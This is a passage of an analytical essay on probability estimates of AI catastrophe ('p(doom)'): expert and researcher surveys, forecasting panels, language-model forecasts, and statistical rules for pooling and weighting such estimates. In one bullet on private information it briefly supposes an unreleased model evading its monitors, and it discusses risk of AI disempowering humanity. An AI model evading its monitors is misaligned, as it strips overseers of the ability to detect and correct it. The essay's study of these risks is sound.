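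But the inside view rose by less than five points, and the headline number by fourteen. Most of that came from a change of method. In 2025 Robins had cut his inside view by a factor of more than ten, partly because predictions of the end of the world have always failed and partly because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. He now thinks that both adjustments were mistakes. Instead he gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, and 40% to himself:

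0.88 + 0.4 × (42.22 − 0.88) = 17.42.

If Robins had kept last year's discount, the new evidence would have raised his probability from 3.4% to only about 4%. He says plainly that he corrected his method, and there's nothing wrong with that. Carlsmith recommends doing so to people who decide that their old figure was a mistake. But a listener who saw only the two headline numbers would think Robins had found evidence strong enough to multiply the odds of doom by six, when the evidence he describes multiplied them by about 1.2. Someone who starts at 1% would go to 5.7% in the first case and 1.2% in the second.

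The decimals in Robins's 17.42% mean very little. He calls the 60% weight "largely arbitrary"; with 50% his answer would be 21.6%, and with 70% it would be 13.3%. He also mentions that he could have combined the two figures on a logarithmic scale, and averaging the log-odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%. "Somewhere between 5% and 20%" would have been as informative as 17.42%, and his list of claims is more informative than either.

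## Surveys and panels: how widely the estimates spread

Hinton's figures are hard to compare because interviewers asked him different questions in different years. A survey avoids that problem by asking many people the same question at the same time. Typical answers in recent surveys and panels still range from 5% to 25%, partly because the organisers asked different people about different disasters.

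| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Deadline | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | none | 5% |
| 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety, February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | AI's dangerous capabilities kill over a million people, cost over $100 billion, or do comparable harm | late 2030 | 21.5% |
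| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | none | 10% |
| Four leading language models, September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |

The 21.5% is an average and the other figures are medians. "Disempowerment" means that people permanently lose control of their future, whether or not they survive.

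### AI researchers in 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. To see whether wording mattered, they randomly gave each person one of three versions of a question about extinction. The 1,321 who got the most general version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures, so a journalist can truthfully report the same answers as "one in twenty" or "one in six".

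A second question asked people to imagine machines that outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among five effects on humanity. The 2,704 people who answered gave the worst effect, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to an earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

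Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part, and people who fear AI may have been keener to answer. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), by the survey's leader, gives several reasons to think this didn't matter much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%. Such people are unlikely to have answered because the subject worried them.

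Some researchers also stayed away because they disliked the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything will eventually exist. The question with the 16.2% mean does not make that assumption, and the one that does had a lower mean of 9%. The two means are not directly comparable, however, because the second question had respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less for the worst one.

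We can estimate how much people like Dietterich could have changed the result. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of those who didn't respond stayed away because of their opinions. Of every 100 researchers invited, 15 answered, so 8.5 would have stayed away because of their opinions and 76.5 for other reasons. Suppose the 8.5 would all have said 0% and the 76.5 think like those who answered. The median for all 100 would then be the respondents' 45th percentile, which was still 5%.

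So the median probably describes the field as it was in 2023, but it is less clear how much thought went into it. The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in Grace's first survey, in 2016. Researchers' timelines changed much more. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the estimate from only a year before. If faster progress makes AI more dangerous, that change should have raised their estimates of the danger at least slightly. Many of them may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", an opinion they could keep despite a lot of news about AI.

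These answers are now three years old. Grace ran another survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but a study from November 2026 still uses the 2023 answers as its comparison. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) covers researchers' concerns more broadly. Grace notes that a survey by O'Donovan's group was 53% larger than hers, but that only 4% of the people invited took part. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a third survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Their probabilities can't be inferred from that preference, because someone who gives extinction a 1% chance might want to stop, while someone who gives it 20% might not, if they think a rival would carry on regardless.

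### People who came because they were worried

The 59 leaders answered in February 2026, shortly before an invitation-only summit on existential risk. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. Half of them gave between 14% and 50%, and the estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. The lowest estimate, 5%, was the same as the median among researchers in 2023.

The invited leaders, who work on the danger, gave a median estimate five times as high as the researchers' but disagreed with each other about as much. The standard deviation was 24 percentage points among the leaders and 23 among the researchers.

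Part of the difference arises because the leaders estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment from any cause, so their 25% includes the risks from nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They also had different ideas of disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

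Selection probably explains much of the rest, since few people devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible. A comment under *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* makes this point about surveys of researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but it doesn't follow that most philosophers are. The comparison doesn't show that the specialists are wrong. A survey taken once can't distinguish people who joined the field because they were worried from people who became worried by studying it.

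The audience for the Harvard discussion of Soares's book gives some idea of how strong selection can be. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event, using nearly the same question that the 1,321 researchers had answered. Before the speakers had a chance to persuade anyone, the median answer was already between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median, and the mean was 50.5%. The word "unimpeded", which was added to the question, and two years of AI progress may also have raised these figures.

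The survey of AI forecasts for 2025 is a milder case. Epoch AI describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional, and three-quarters of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI above 10%. Anyone told that "AI experts" put the risk at some figure should therefore ask how the organisers found those experts.

### A million deaths or 800 million

The highest short-run figures come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, from false information to weapons, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of being catastrophic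 if organisations took no new precautions. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks were still above 10%.

These numbers are far more alarming than the tournament's, but they are not directly comparable because the Delphi study set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. The tournament's threshold was over 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's could be met by a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, so an expert might have had in mind a single very expensive cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues warn that these different kinds of harm may not be equally severe. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be comparable to 100 million deaths instead of one million.

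The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, shows how much the threshold matters, because its members answered questions about both large and small disasters. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

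The median expert in that wave gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If such an event happened, the experts put the chance that it would come by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031, close to many of the Delphi figures. Yet the panel's median for AI killing more than 10% of people by 2030 was 0.3%. These probabilities, given by the same panel in the same month, differ by a factor of about fifty because the institute had described two different events.

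The superforecasters put the probability of the smaller event at 70%, higher than the experts did, while the public put it at 35%. Despite their low estimates of catastrophe in 2022, the superforecasters evidently don't think AI is harmless. They disagree with the experts mostly about how bad the harm could get.

The threshold doesn't explain everything, since the Delphi panel gave its worst single risk, dangerous AI capabilities, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, even though a million deaths is a far harder test than 50. Saeri and colleagues report a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for this figure, which describes the uncertainty in the panel's average rather than the range of expert opinion. If only 50 people had rated this risk, an interval that wide would imply a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points between individuals, and more raters would imply a larger one.

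### How much depends on the speed of progress

LEAP's experts also estimated the risk under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median probabilities that AI kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
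|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the panel's estimates, rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by more than twelve before 2030. Optimists and pessimists gave the same main reason: governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

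Two experts could therefore agree about how dangerous each kind of future is and still give p(doom) estimates of 2% and 10%, because one is sure that progress will be slow and the other is sure it will be rapid. They could settle their disagreement about the speed of progress by 2030.

A listener can also replace the panel's views on speed with his own. To do so, he needs a figure for progress between slow and rapid. *Introducing LEAP* says that in an earlier wave the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress and 28% to slow, which leaves 49% for something in between. With those weights, the overall 5% by 2100 implies a risk of about 4.4% in the middle scenario:

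0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 4.4% ≈ 5%.

Medians don't have to combine so neatly, but the same calculation also gives sensible middle values for 2030 and 2050, so the panel's answers seem roughly consistent. Someone who gives rapid progress a 60% chance and slow progress 10% would get 7.5% by 2100.

The 23% and 28% may not be probabilities, however, because the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. If all the panellists will agree, the expected share for a scenario equals its probability. But if a quarter of the panel will call almost any future "rapid", a forecaster could answer 25% for that scenario even if certain that most of the panel will choose another.

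Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the disagreement. Someone who was certain of rapid progress but otherwise used the median expert's figures would put the probability of catastrophe at no more than 10%. A researcher who says 70% must therefore either think powerful AI is much more dangerous than the panel does or be counting disempowerment without mass death. The sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 debate likewise disagreed much more about the danger than about when AI would outperform people.

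Forecasters also disagree about what counts as an AI catastrophe. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If terrorists use a chatbot to design a virus, one forecaster will count the resulting pandemic as an AI catastrophe, while another will attribute it to the virus.

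A median also hides how unsure each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, across all its forecasts, about half of the variation comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of those forecasts were of quantities such as electricity use, and nobody can divide up an extinction probability in the same way.

LEAP's main advantage over a one-off survey is that the Forecasting Research Institute can ask the same panel again. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it first did this in the eighth wave, repeating a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. If it also repeats the catastrophe questions, readers will be able to see how panelists change their minds without wondering whether the definition has changed.

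### 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey. Each model answered five times without web access, and Kauk averaged its answers. The median across models was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the standard deviation among the researchers.

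The models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had thought about the question separately, because the models probably learned from many of the same texts, including reports of what experts think. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and others may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. The models' estimate of 10% also falls between the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2%. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and that developers' efforts to shape the models' behaviour may have narrowed the spread further.

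More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (fragments of words) to 13.2% at $16. Newer models also agreed with each other more closely than older ones did. Kauk suggests one possible explanation, that capable models are starting to understand what they can do, and proposes testing it by training models without any published estimates.

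Until someone runs that test, recall seems the better explanation for the 10%. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, though one might expect more change if it were working out the answer from evidence. At the maximum setting, longer reasoning raised the top of the range that each model gave around its probability by 2.7 percentage points, but no outcome could show such a range to be wrong.

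Individual answers were also erratic. Nearly half of the variation Kauk found among them came from asking the same model again, and the rest came from differences between models and settings. Someone who gets a p(doom) of 8% from a chatbot on Monday and 12% on Tuesday has probably learned nothing about AI risk.

### A weekly forecast from four models

The Forecasting Research Institute uses language models more carefully in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard that collects new forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The institute picks the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family, and publishes the unweighted median of their answers.

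On 10 September 2026 the four models gave these probabilities for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people:

| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| From any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The models' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was not far from that of LEAP's experts, but it was three times as high by 2050 and more than twice as high by 2100. The models' estimates also differed from each other. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Since the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, the other two estimates must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%.

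The headline number therefore depends on which models qualify. If a new model that gave the same estimate as Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the figure for 2050 would fall from 6% to below 4% without any new information about the world. OpenAI and Anthropic made all four of the September models, so a tendency that either company trains into its models could affect half of the panel.

The institute argues that the forecasts deserve trust because the best models now match superforecasters on ForecastBench. That is good evidence of accuracy on questions that resolve soon, but such questions rarely reveal whether a forecaster inflates small probabilities. Superforecasters have no track record on catastrophes, so matching them doesn't give the models one. The models also estimate long-run risk very differently from superforecasters, despite similar accuracy on short-run questions. Their 12.3% by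 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, and close to the 12% that Hadshar reports for that tournament's AI experts.

The models' estimates could resemble the experts' by coincidence, or because the models read the experts' figures. Unlike Kauk's models, these four can search the web, where the medians from the tournament and LEAP are easy to find. A forecaster with good judgement should look at such figures, but if the models shift their estimates towards them, the agreement adds less support than it seems to.

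The dashboard's forecasts of smaller disasters should be easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks the models about harm from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, at several levels of severity, including 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Disasters of that size are rare, but they happen often enough for an organiser to score the forecasts eventually.

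## Combining experts' numbers and weighting a single one

The Forecasting Research Institute could have published the mean of its four models' forecasts instead of the median. The choice hardly matters when forecasters mostly agree, but matters a lot when they disagree as much as people do about AI. Suppose five experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%.

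### Three rules and five experts

Three simple rules turn these answers into a pooled estimate:

- The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts, which is 23.2%.
- The median is the middle answer, 5%.
- The geometric mean of odds uses each expert's odds, p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 9. The analyst multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root to get the pooled odds O, and converts back with O/(1 + O). Here O is about 0.065, which gives 6.1%. Averaging the experts' log-odds gives the same answer.

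The three rules respond very differently when the panel changes:

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Without the 90% expert | 6.5% | 3% | 1.9% |
| The 20% expert moves to 40% | 27.2% | 5% | 7.4% |
| The 0.1% expert moves to 0.001% | 23.2% | 5% | 2.5% |

The 90% expert contributes 18 of the mean's 23.2 percentage points, and leaving her out would reduce the mean by more than two-thirds. The geometric mean of odds is also sensitive to a single expert, the most sceptical one. It more than halves if her probability falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and it would be zero if she said zero, whatever the other four said.

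### What each rule assumes

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the clearest case for the mean. Suppose one expert has taken everything into account, the others have nothing to add, and the listener doesn't know which expert that is. The listener should then give each expert's probability an equal chance of being right, which gives the mean.

The mean also keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The mean gives every event one third. The geometric mean of odds gives every event about 32.5%, so the three add up to less than 100%. An analyst could scale them up to 100%, but then the probability of the first event would depend on whether anybody had asked about the other two. A panel could have this problem if it estimated extinction, permanent disempowerment and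 neither as three separate questions.

One reader of that essay objected with a lottery example. Nine people say that a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, so anyone who trusted it would buy tickets. Another reader replied that the tenth person is sometimes the only one who knows the answer. If ten people are asked how likely they are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, nine might calculate that any given sequence is very rare, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every strain of Covid. The ten numbers are the same in both examples, so no formula that uses only the numbers can be right in both.

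The median protects a panel from a few careless or mischievous answers. It also ignores a lot of real information, such as the expert's move from 20% to 40%, and it does worse than the mean if the outliers are right.

The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that when all the experts change their odds by the same factor, it changes by that factor too. Suppose an incident convinces all five experts to double their odds of extinction. The geometric mean of their odds also doubles, but the arithmetic mean of their probabilities rises only from 23.2% to 28.0%, which multiplies the corresponding odds by 1.28.

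A defender of the mean can answer this by changing the weights. The 90% expert thought such an incident more likely than the others did, so she deserves more weight after it happens. If the listener adjusts all five weights this way, the weighted mean rises to 37.7% and its odds exactly double. The argument therefore counts against a mean with fixed weights. *support for geometric pooling* describes a related result. When everyone starts from the same prior probabilities, no fixed set of positive weights on the experts' probabilities can in general reproduce what a listener would conclude by treating those probabilities as evidence.

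The geometric mean of odds also gives extreme answers more influence, which is sensible if extreme answers come from people who know more. Another reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated calibrated experts who each look at the same unfolding evidence at a random moment. Nobody knows who looked last, but later forecasts tend to be more extreme. The geometric mean of odds beat the average of probabilities across a wide range of settings. This result is less helpful for AI, because LeCun's old figure was below 0.01% and Yampolskiy's is above 99%, so at least one of them must be extreme for some reason other than knowing more.

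### Extremising, and the starting point it needs

Forecasting researchers often extremise a pooled estimate, which usually means moving it further from 50%. A common formula raises the pooled odds, O, to a power a greater than 1 and converts the result to a probability, Oᵃ/(1 + Oᵃ). With a = 1.5, the five experts' 6.1% becomes 1.6%. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) derived a one-parameter rule of this kind in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* and applied it to forecasts from more than 1,300 people.

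A combined forecast can be more confident than each of the individual forecasts because people know different things. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives the example of forecasters who read different articles about a presidential election. If each of them gives a candidate a 70% chance for different reasons, someone who had read all the articles could be more than 70% sure.

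Whether extremising is right depends on how much the experts' information overlaps. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of loan defaults in which we can check this by counting. An expert who has seen no borrowers gives the next one a 50% chance of defaulting, and an expert who has seen n borrowers, d of whom defaulted, gives a chance of (d + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the first expert saw two borrowers who both defaulted and says 75%, while the second saw two borrowers, one of whom defaulted, and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

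If the two experts looked at four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted. Someone who knew this would say 4/6, or 66.7%, so extremising the average is right. If one of the defaulters was in both samples, there were only three borrowers and two defaults. The answer is then 3/5, or 60%, which is closer to 50% than the average. With enough shared information, the listener should make the pooled estimate less extreme than the average.

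Lichtendahl and colleagues also argue that a forecast should count as extreme when it's far from the base rate, not from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows how much the starting point matters. If two experts start at 50% and independent evidence brings each down to 25%, a listener who combines their evidence should go down to 10%. If they start at 10% and independent evidence brings each up to 25%, the listener should go up to 50%.

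For AI extinction, it is therefore open to dispute whether extremising should raise or lower the probability. Extremising the five experts' 6.1% away from 50% lowered it to 1.6%. The same adjustment away from a base rate of 1% raises it to 14.3%, and away from 0.1% raises it to 34.6%. Nobody knows the base rate for extinction by a new technology, so applying the usual formula to p(doom)s requires first settling much of what the experts disagree about.

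### Which rule did best on questions with answers

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, compared pooling rules on four years of Good Judgment Project forecasts, using yes-or-no questions open for at most 180 days. A month before the answers were known, averaging untrained people's probabilities cancelled random errors, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. But averaging also worsened the score by about 0.02, mainly because averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%.

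Averaging on a stretched scale removed almost all of that extra bias. Satopää and colleagues used probits, which are very similar to log-odds. A more complicated Bayesian rule did better still, because it is designed to separate random disagreement from real differences in knowledge. In the one year with suitable data, a prediction market beat every other method that doesn't need forecasters' past results. Among superforecasters, the differences between the statistical rules were small and not significant, so a plain average worked about as well as the others.

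Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, tested a larger collection of rules on three sets of forecasts. Two came from geopolitical tournaments. For the third, researchers at a workshop in the Netherlands estimated whether 25 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences had held up when other teams repeated the studies. Most rules performed similarly, and most beat the simple average and the median. Hanea and colleagues had to use the known outcomes to set the strength of their extremising rule, and no such outcomes are available for extinction.

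These results favour log-odds over plain averages for ordinary crowds on ordinary questions, but they provide very little evidence about probabilities below 1%. Satopää and colleagues changed every forecast of zero to 1% before pooling, so we can't learn from their data how to combine one expert's 0.1% with another's 0.001%. The end-of-scale effect, which inflates averages of small probabilities, is still a reason to avoid the mean if the experts are all making noisy guesses at the same small number. It doesn't apply if one of them has understood something the others have missed.

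### Why a hundred experts can be worth little more than one

All of these rules work better when experts make different mistakes. Suppose each expert's estimate has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in the average of n estimates is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With independent experts it would be v/n. So n correlated experts are worth

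m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At r = 0.8, 100 experts are worth 100/80.2, or about 1.25. A million would be worth no more, because m can never exceed 1/r. An eleventh expert who joins ten others adds less than 0.003 of an independent opinion.

Lichtendahl and colleagues arrive at the same quantity in a model where the experts' information follows a bell curve. Each expert gets a weight of 1/(1 + (n − 1)r), so the weights add up to m. The base rate gets a negative weight, to cancel the repeated counting of what everybody knew at the start. In log-odds, a simple version of their rule is

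pooled estimate = base rate + m × (experts' average − base rate).

If the listener and all five experts would have said 1% before seeing any evidence, the rule gives:

| Correlation r | Five experts are worth | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 99.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 64.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 18.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.1% |

The first row follows from the assumption, absurd as it looks. To get from 1% to 90%, the most worried expert must have seen evidence 891 times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. If that evidence is sound, and separate from everything the others know, it should outweigh their doubts. Few people would believe that anybody's p(doom) is based on evidence that strong. More likely, she started from a different base rate or weighed the same evidence differently.

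The size of the disagreement supports this reading. Satopää and colleagues point out that extreme disagreement is possible only if some of the judgements contain random error. They also found that when forecasters worked in teams and shared what they knew, their remaining disagreements came almost entirely from such error. AI experts have been reading each other's work for years, so a wide range of p(doom)s doesn't necessarily reflect much separate knowledge.

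Nobody can measure r for extinction forecasts, because that would require many such forecasts with known outcomes. One reason to expect r to be high is that experts share arguments. Many people who worry about AI learned the same few arguments for why a superintelligent system would be hard to control, and many sceptics rely on the argument that earlier predictions of doom failed. If one of these arguments has a flaw, everyone who relies on it is wrong in the same direction.

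Published figures also anchor later estimates. Hinton called 10% reasonable after an interviewer quoted Hubinger's number to him, and anyone who answers a survey today can look up earlier responses. Someone who would have said 2% on her own may say 5% because she knows 5% is the usual answer. Her answer will then count as further support for 5% in the next survey.

People who already fear AI are more likely to work on its safety. This selection can make a group's estimates too high even if each member reasoned independently. It also means that the pooled estimate of worried experts and sceptics depends largely on how many of each the organiser invites.

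### How far one expert should move a listener

A listener usually hears one number at a time and already has an opinion. The decision theorist Peter Morris, quoted by Lichtendahl and colleagues, wrote in 1974 that an expert's probability represents her state of information, but to the decision-maker it "is information". The listener has to decide how strong that information is.

A simple model is to move his own log-odds part of the way towards the expert's:

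new log-odds = own log-odds + w × (expert's log-odds − own log-odds),

where w is the weight he gives her, from 0 to 1. Suppose he starts at 1% and hears an expert say 20%. His log-odds are −4.60 and hers are −1.39. With w = 0.3, he moves up by 0.3 × 3.21 = 0.96, to −3.63, which is a probability of 2.6%. Other weights give:

| Weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
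| New probability | 1% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 11.6% | 20% |

If he averaged the probabilities with the same weight of 0.3, he would get 6.7%. That would be right if he thought there was a 30% chance that her figure is correct and a 70% chance that his is. Averaging the log-odds is better if he thinks both figures are rough estimates of the same probability.

On that view, if his errors and hers are independent, he should set w equal to the variance of his errors divided by the sum of both variances, measured in log-odds. A weight of 0.3 therefore implies that he trusts his own guess more than hers. If his odds are typically wrong by a factor of ten, he is assuming that hers are typically wrong by a factor of about 34. That would be arrogant if he made up his 1% on the spot, but it could be reasonable if his 1% already summarises the views of many other experts.

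The order in which he hears the experts can also affect his result. Suppose he next hears a sceptic say 0.01% and gives that a weight of 0.3 too. Moving from 2.6% towards the sceptic takes him to 0.5%, but he would have ended at 1.0% if he had heard the sceptic first. He can avoid favouring whoever spoke last by calculating both moves from his original 1%, which gives 0.7%. If two experts share most of their information, he should give each a smaller weight than either would get alone.

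Several things should change the weight:

- Private information raises it, if it bears on the question. An employee who has watched an unreleased model evade its monitors knows something that the public doesn't. An employee who has only seen next year's revenue forecasts probably has little to add about extinction. The extra weight should shrink once the information becomes public and the listener has taken it into account.
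- Shown reasoning usually raises it. Hanea and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that people who gave more distinct reasons for their estimates were more accurate on average. Reasons also let the listener see which parts he had already considered, so that he doesn't count them twice.
- Independence raises it. A sceptic who changes her mind after running her own experiments deserves more weight than the tenth person to repeat a colleague's figure.
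- Tested calibration can raise or lower it. The listener should also correct the number before moving towards it. If the things to which an expert gives 20% happen only 5% of the time, he should treat her 20% as 5%, and with a weight of 0.3 he would go from 1% to 1.6%. Hanea and colleagues warn that testing people on probabilities takes many more questions than testing them on quantities, so ten questions won't be enough to work out the correction.

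The listener can also use different weights for different parts of a forecast. Suppose the expert's 20% comes from a 50% chance of superintelligence this century and a 40% chance that it kills everyone if it arrives, while he had put both at 10%. He might give her a weight of 0.8 on the first, since she builds these systems, and only 0.2 on the second, which also depends on politics and war. His new estimates would be 39% and 14%, for a total of 5.4%. He can do this only if she explains how she reached 20%, which is another reason to ask.

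### Whether to defer at all

Full deference, which means setting w to 1, is correct under one set of conditions. Lichtendahl and colleagues build their model so that a listener who hears from a single calibrated expert, and knows nothing that she doesn't, adopts her probability as his own. Many people treat a weather forecast this way.

The philosophical case for deferring also covers experts who are merely better informed than the listener. Before the listener hears such an expert's number, he expects it to be closer to the truth than his own. If he then discounts it only because it surprised him, he is using his own opinion to judge the person who was supposed to correct it. He could dismiss any expert this way, and would learn only from those who already agreed with him. Having thought the matter through doesn't justify discounting her number either, since she has done that too, probably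 for longer.

One objection to deferring to a single expert is that the listener has to choose which one. He will be worried if he defers to Hinton but not if he defers to LeCun, and he needs some opinion of his own about AI to choose between them. He could defer to a pool of experts instead, but then he has to decide who belongs in it and how to combine their estimates.

A second objection is that an expert's number only summarizes her reasons, so it should add little once the listener has heard those reasons and can judge them. If he has found a clear mistake in the argument behind her 20%, it would be odd to keep moving towards 20% because she is an expert. But he should also consider how often an amateur who believes he has found a clear mistake is right. He might give her number much less weight if other specialists confirm the mistake, and only slightly less if nobody else can see it.

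Deference can also corrupt the evidence for everybody else. Suppose ten people independently believe 1%, then hear the same expert say 20% and all move to 2.6%. A survey of the ten will seem to show ten independent estimates of 2.6%, and anyone who pools their answers with the expert's will count her opinion eleven times. To prevent this, people can give surveys the probability they would hold without deferring to anyone. They should use the probability they reach after taking other people's views into account for their own decisions.

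For a private decision, such as whether to change careers, I think the stronger case is for giving experts substantial weight. A government that wants to restrict other people also has to justify itself to citizens who don't share its trust in the expert, and pointing to the expert's opinion isn't enough to do that.

### Whether the mean exaggerates the danger

Decisions usually need a single probability, which reopens the dispute over means. Critics of the mean say it misleads when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Four of the five experts in the example gave a figure below the mean of 23.2%, and three put the risk at 5% or less. A minister who hears "23%" might think most experts see a serious danger, when one person's estimate accounts for most of that figure. The critics would rather report a typical value such as 6.1%, or preferably the whole spread.

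The argument for the arithmetic mean is that expected harm depends on it. Suppose 90% of the balls in one urn are red and 0.1% in another, and a coin toss decides which urn you draw from. The chance of drawing red is 45%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 8.7%, and anyone who offered bets on red at those odds would soon lose a lot of money. Similarly, if the listener thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to have the right probability, his own probability of extinction is the mean of theirs, 23.2%, even if that number is untypical of the five.

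Both sides are right about different situations. In the urn example, exactly one of the alternatives is true. The experts' figures may instead be noisy guesses at the same probability, in which case the 90% may be mostly noise. It is sensible to pool the guesses first, using log-odds if they seem noisy, and then take the mean over whatever uncertainty remains. Suppose the listener pools the five figures at about 6%, but thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 2%, 6% or 18%. For decisions he should use the average of those three, 8.7%. The critics' advice to report the whole spread is still good, since it shows him how much of the risk depends on the 90% expert being right.

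### When 1% or 10% changes the decision

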